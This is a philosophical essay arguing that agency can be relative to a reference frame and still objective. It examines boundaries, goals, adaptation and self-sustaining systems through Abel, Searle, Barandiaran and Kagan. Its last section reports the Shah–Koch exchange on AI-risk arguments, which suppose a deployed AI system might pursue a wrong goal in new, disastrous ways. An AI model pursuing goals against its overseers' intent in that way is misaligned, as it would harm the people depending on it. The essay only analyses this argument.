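Before asking whether an eater pursues a goal, an observer has to decide which cells belong to it, which changes count as its actions and which goals to consider. Abel and colleagues call these decisions a *reference frame* and argue that any system has agency only relative to one. Many ordinary facts are also relative to something, and people can still get them wrong, so accepting this view need not mean accepting the relativity charge.

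### Four commitments

Abel and colleagues describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first choosing a frame of reference.

They illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick. The stick may be part of what the person acts and perceives with, or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, if a program learns with a neural network, an observer can draw the boundary around the whole network or only around its last few layers, and the best policy may differ between the two.

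The source of an action can be just as unclear. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball falls because of energy from the ball and its operator. An observer needs a list of causal variables to say where an action originates, and the answer can change with the list, as the three graphs of a thermometer showed.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the case of goals with a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. An observer can say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20°, or that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, the observer needs a principle, such as a preference for short descriptions or Dennett's requirement that the goal be useful for prediction.

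Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation. Suppose a system follows a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs. It adapts if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a frame because all the conditions for agency depend on one. They describe their argument as purely philosophical. They list what a frame must contain but leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof of their main claim to later work.

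### From "relative" to "arbitrary"

Abel and colleagues also call the commitments in a frame arbitrary, but their argument doesn't establish this. They claim that two plausible lists of variables sometimes give different answers about the source of an action, and that many systems adapt according to one frame but not another. This shows that the choice of frame matters for some systems, but not that plausible frames disagree about every system.

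Suppose a woman finds her way across a dark room by tapping with a stick. An observer can draw a boundary around her that includes the stick, so that her input is contact at its tip and her output is the tip's movement. The observer can also leave the stick out, so that her input is pressure on her palm and her output is her hand's movement. Under either description, she finds a new way to the door when somebody rearranges the furniture, so she seems to be an agent under both. A boundary around the stick alone would give a different answer, but about the stick rather than the woman.

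Whether the broken thermostat is an agent also doesn't depend on the frame, though Abel and colleagues don't point this out. A frame specifies which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, and this thermostat's output never changes, so it is not an agent in any frame, even if an observer accepts its goal. If a boiler with its own sensor switches on and off to carry out the constant instruction, an observer who includes the boiler will find behaviour that changes, but this is a different system.

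Whether a working thermostat adapts depends on the frame. It does if any response to the temperature counts, but not if its rule has to change. Responding to the temperature and changing its rule are different properties, and both observers can agree that the thermostat has the first and lacks the second. Similarly, if one geographer calls anything above 600 metres a mountain and another requires 1,000, they will classify an 800-metre hill differently even though its height is a matter of fact.

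Abel and colleagues suggest that one could turn Dennett's account into a principle for preferring the frames that predict or explain best, but they say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. If any of them is, some frames are better than others.

### A passenger on a train

Velocity is the standard example of something relative to a frame. If a passenger walks at 1.5 metres per second towards the front of a train travelling at 30, her velocity is 1.5 metres per second relative to the train and 31.5 relative to the ground. Her velocity is still a matter of fact. Anyone on the train who measures it correctly gets 1.5, and can calculate her velocity relative to the ground by adding 30. At speeds close to that of light, the conversion is more complicated but just as exact.

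Agency can have a definite value in each frame if the observer states the frame fully. For example, MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness has a single value once the environment, the options and the possible goals are fixed, although Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. But the instruction "count meaningful goals" alone doesn't fully specify a frame, just as "1.5 metres per second relative to something" doesn't fully specify a velocity.

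Rules for passing between frames are harder to find, though we have a fairly good one for converting *behaviour* from one boundary to another. If the woman's stick is one metre long and pivots at her wrist, turning it by 10° moves the tip about 17 centimetres. Someone who knows the stick's length can convert a record of her hand's movements into a record of the tip's, or the reverse. They need the length because turning a two-metre stick by 5° moves the tip just as far.

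No similar rule converts the answer to "is it an agent?" from one frame to another. Suppose a thermostat and a mouse both count as agents in a frame that accepts any response to an input. In a frame that requires a system to change how it responds to inputs, only the mouse counts, because it learns. An observer who knows the answers in the first frame, and exactly how the frames differ, still has to examine the thermostat and the mouse again to get the answers in the second.

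Some partial rules relate agency in different frames. If two frames have the same boundary and variables, and one allows every goal and kind of adaptation the other does, then anything that is an agent in the stricter frame is also an agent in the more permissive one. The reverse need not hold. Similarly, the invariance theorem limits how much a change of language can alter the length of a description, but it doesn't determine how much the length of any particular description will change.

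A property that depends on a frame can be a matter of fact even if no rule converts it from one frame to another. An amount of chocolate that is harmless to a person can poison a dog of the same weight. Whether a given dose will poison a dog is a fact, even though the safe dose for dogs can't be calculated from the safe dose for people and has to be found by studying dogs.

The rule for converting velocities gives us reason to think that the measurements from the train and the ground concern the same motion. We have no such rule for agency, so agency in one frame and agency in another may be two different properties with the same name. Abel and colleagues want to base a science of agency on frames, and such a science would need to show that its results in different frames are related.

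### Searle's screwdriver

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, distinguishes two meanings of "objective". A judgment is *epistemically* objective if its truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes or feelings. "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during 1632" is objective in this sense, unlike "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens". A thing is *ontologically* objective if it exists independently of anyone's mind, as a mountain does and a pain does not. A judgment can be epistemically objective even if it is about something that isn't ontologically objective. For example, a man who reports a pain in his back is stating an objective fact about something that exists only because he feels it.

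Searle's main example is a screwdriver. It has a certain mass and chemical composition whatever anyone thinks of it, but it is a screwdriver only because people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one. It is still an objectively ascertainable fact that it is a screwdriver. Similarly, a stone may be a paperweight only because somebody uses it to hold down papers, but a visitor who denies this is mistaken.

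So even if being an agent depended on observers as much as being a screwdriver does, claims about agency could still be objectively true or false. "The thermostat is an agent for the householder" would be true if treating it as one improved the householder's predictions, and the engineer could confirm this.

Agency relative to a frame seems to depend on observers less than being a screwdriver does. Searle's rough test for whether a feature depends on observers is whether it could have existed if there had never been any sentient beings. Nothing could have been a screwdriver without them. But a river could flow at two metres per second relative to its bank before there was anyone to measure it, and a bacterium could swim towards food before anyone had drawn a boundary around it. A frame is a standard, and things can meet a standard that nobody has yet thought of. People choose which frame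 to use, but their choice doesn't create the facts they find.

How useful the intentional stance is to a particular householder depends on what that householder knows. But we can define usefulness without referring to any particular person, by specifying what a predictor knows and how much it can calculate. There is then a fact about whether the stance would help such a predictor, even if no such predictor exists.

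Searle would not treat human agency this way, because he holds that people's goals are intrinsic to them, and that the same is true of their mental states that make a piece of metal count as a screwdriver.

### Systems that draw their own boundaries

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, argue against letting observers draw an agent's boundary. Abel and colleagues take their conditions mainly from this paper but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. An observer can group a table, a pen and a lamp as a "workplace", but only their usefulness to somebody makes them one thing. If agents were unified only in this way, every agent would need another agent to draw its boundary, which would need another, and so on forever. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a genuine agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings.

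This is a good objection to the view that a boundary exists only after somebody draws it. But it doesn't refute the view that agency is relative to a boundary, because a region of space has an edge whether or not anyone traces it.

Barandiaran and colleagues' own account starts from living cells. A cell's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. More generally, they define an individual as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and supports at least one other. Any process cut off from the network would tend to run down. The sugar outside a cell supports the network but normally doesn't depend on it, so it belongs to the environment.

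An agent must also be the source of what it does, which is difficult to define. If acting meant supplying the energy, a bird gliding on the wind would hardly be acting. Statistics about what influences what don't help much either, because someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air in almost the same way as someone who falls. Barandiaran and colleagues instead require the system to change the conditions under which it interacts with its environment. They write this as

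d*S*/d*t* = F_Q(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = G_Q(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = H_T(*S*)

Here *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The top two equations treat the system and the environment alike. The bottom one applies only during a period T in which the system's own state changes one or more of those conditions, *p*. For example, the diver's muscles end her contact with the ground, and she then falls under gravity.

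Finally, the system must act according to a norm of its own, which in the simplest cases is to keep its network of processes going. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five cases.

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve its own norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell |
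| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under this definition, only the bacterium is an agent. The definition also seems to exclude the lectern, the thermostat and the chess computer, since none of them keeps itself going. It therefore avoids the triviality charge without relying on what any observer can predict. A Martian who understood the chemistry would have to agree that the bacterium's membrane and reactions depend on each other.

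But Barandiaran and colleagues' account still depends partly on a choice of frame. Their criterion for picking out individuals, which they call objective, applies to "a set of processes" that somebody has to supply. Suppose some bacteria in an animal's gut make a vitamin the animal needs and get sugar from its meals. If the list of processes covers only the bacteria and the sugar, the sugar supply belongs to the environment. If the list also includes the animal's metabolism, the sugar supply both supports the bacteria and depends on them, so it becomes part of a larger individual.

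Barandiaran and colleagues allow self-sustaining systems to overlap, so they can accept both individuals. They also count a system as an agent only in relation to a particular interaction with its environment, so a cell can be an agent when it swims but not when water seeps through its membrane. Neither kind of relativity is very troubling, because anyone who specifies the same processes and the same interaction should get the same answer.

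The norm is a more serious difficulty. Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that habits, patterns of brain activity and social processes may form self-sustaining networks, as the chemistry of life does. A hunger striker's refusal to eat harms the network that keeps her body alive, but it may help sustain a political movement or her own convictions. Whether her refusal meets or breaks a norm therefore depends on which network an observer considers.

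Searle raises a deeper objection to norms of this kind. He argues that we can say the heart's function is to pump blood only because we already value survival. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one. On his view, nature contains causes and effects, but nothing in it counts as a failure until someone judges it by a value.

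Barandiaran and colleagues would reply that an organism has to do certain things to stay in existence, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. Searle can accept that some changes would destroy the organism and deny only that it *ought* to avoid them. A definition of agency may need only the causal fact that those changes would destroy it. But an observer still has to decide that staying in existence is the kind of goal that matters, rather than, say, winning at chess, and that decision is one of the commitments that make up Abel and colleagues' frames.

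In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or merely a term people apply to them. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) argues that self-sustaining systems ground a distinct form of causality, in which actions replace events, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. This would give agency a stronger claim to be part of nature. But a Martian could predict a bacterium's behaviour from ordinary chemistry, so the new form of causality would have to be a way of organising ordinary causes, not an addition to them.

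### Rules that change

Another way to avoid depending on the observer is to look at how a system processes information. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) reject Abel and colleagues' view because they think it makes agency a property of a perspective, and therefore not an objective feature of a system. The example of the passenger on the train shows that this doesn't follow, but Kagan and colleagues also offer an alternative, which divides systems into three classes according to how an input *I* produces an output *R*.

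| Class | Relation between input and output, apart from noise | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| I | *R*(*t*) = α(*t*) × *I*(*t*) | The system scales its input and has no memory |
| II | *R*(*t*) = T[*I*(*t*)] | The system transforms its input by a fixed rule and may have a memory |
| III | *R*ₜ = Tₜ[*I*ₜ], with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, *R*ₜ) | The rule itself changes after each output |

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough. They simulated one device from each class and plotted its output against a regularly varying input. A simplified thermostat produced two straight lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it, repeatedly traced the same loop. A memristor that also slowly adjusted its own sensitivity produced a loop that drifted. So an observer can look for changes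 in the rule by measuring a system, without asking whether anyone finds it useful to ascribe goals to it.

However, the classes depend on how the observer describes the system. Kagan and colleagues put "on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" for control that switches between on and off. An observer can often choose whether to call something a change in the system's rule or a change in its memory.

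Suppose a device multiplies its input by a stored number, which starts at 2 and is halved whenever the output exceeds 10. It receives 6 and gives 12, then receives 6 again and gives 6. We can say that its rule changed from "double the input" to "leave the input unchanged", which puts it in Class III. We can also say that it followed one rule throughout, "multiply the input by the stored number, and halve that number if the result exceeds 10", and that only the stored number changed, which puts it in Class II.

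Kagan and colleagues describe the ordinary memristor in the latter way. Its resistance changes, but they put it in Class II because the equations governing the change stay the same. The equations governing the adaptive memristor's adjustments also stay the same, so one could count those adjustments as part of its memory and put it in Class II too.

The difference between the two memristors is still real, because the slow adjustments affect how strongly the adaptive one responds. To measure this, Kagan and colleagues estimated each device's response over successive windows of about four seconds. Anyone who used the same input and windows would find that the adaptive memristor's response kept changing, while the ordinary one's settled down. The proposed condition for agency is therefore measurable, but it depends on the choice of time scale and on where the line between memory and rule is drawn,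 both of which belong in a frame.

### Why should the predictions continue to hold?

Even if observers agree on a frame, they may have tested a system only in familiar situations. Rohin Shah and Jack Koch discussed this in 2021, after Koch's commentary for AI safety researchers applied Dennett's definition to the word "agent".

Shah largely accepted the definition as an account of the human concept of agency, but objected that it is not enough to support arguments about the dangers of AI. According to those arguments, an AI system may do something new and disastrous once people deploy it. People usually explain this by saying that the system pursues a goal, and that the goal is the wrong one. If "pursues a goal" means only that the intentional stance predicts the system's behaviour, this explanation raises the same question again. The stance has worked in the situations observed so far, but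 none of them involved human extinction, so we still need a reason to expect it to work in one that does.

Shah thought the answer would have to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside, trends in earlier systems, or the kinds of solutions training tends to produce.

Koch replied that we could require the description of the system's beliefs and goals to keep predicting its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, not just to fit its past behaviour. To construct such a description, we would want it to match the causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which would require assumptions about the system's internal structure and training. Koch saw these assumptions as adding to the intentional stance rather than replacing it. The stance defines "agent", and the assumptions explain why a particular system will go on behaving like one. He conceded that the stance alone could not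 support the argument about risk, and Shah agreed with his reply.

Koch's stricter requirement does improve the definition. It makes agency a claim about a system's policy, rather than about a recorded trajectory, as the looser reading did. Suppose someone uses a hidden magnet to steer a steel ball towards a coin on a table. An observer who ascribes to the ball a desire for the coin may predict its movements perfectly. The ball is an agent under the looser reading but not under the stricter one, because it wouldn't move towards the coin on a table without a magnet.

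But the requirement doesn't reduce the evidence anyone needs. An observer using the looser definition can easily establish that a system is an agent, but then needs a further reason to expect it to pursue its goal in new situations. The stricter definition makes that expectation part of being an agent, so the observer needs the same reason before calling the system one. It would then be circular to say that the system will keep pursuing its goal because it is an agent, like saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it is a sleeping pill.

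A reason to expect predictions that treat a system as an agent to hold in unfamiliar situations could come from disturbing the system, changing the effects of its actions, or finding out how it works. The world-model theorems could help too, but they assume that an agent succeeds at a wide range of goals or after many changes, which a record from a few familiar situations can't establish. The observer also has to say which unfamiliar situations the claim covers, since no system behaves like an agent in all of them. An unconscious person doesn't, and neither does a flooded chess computer. Once the observer has specified the range, whether the predictions would hold throughout it is a matter of fact, even if nobody has been able to check.
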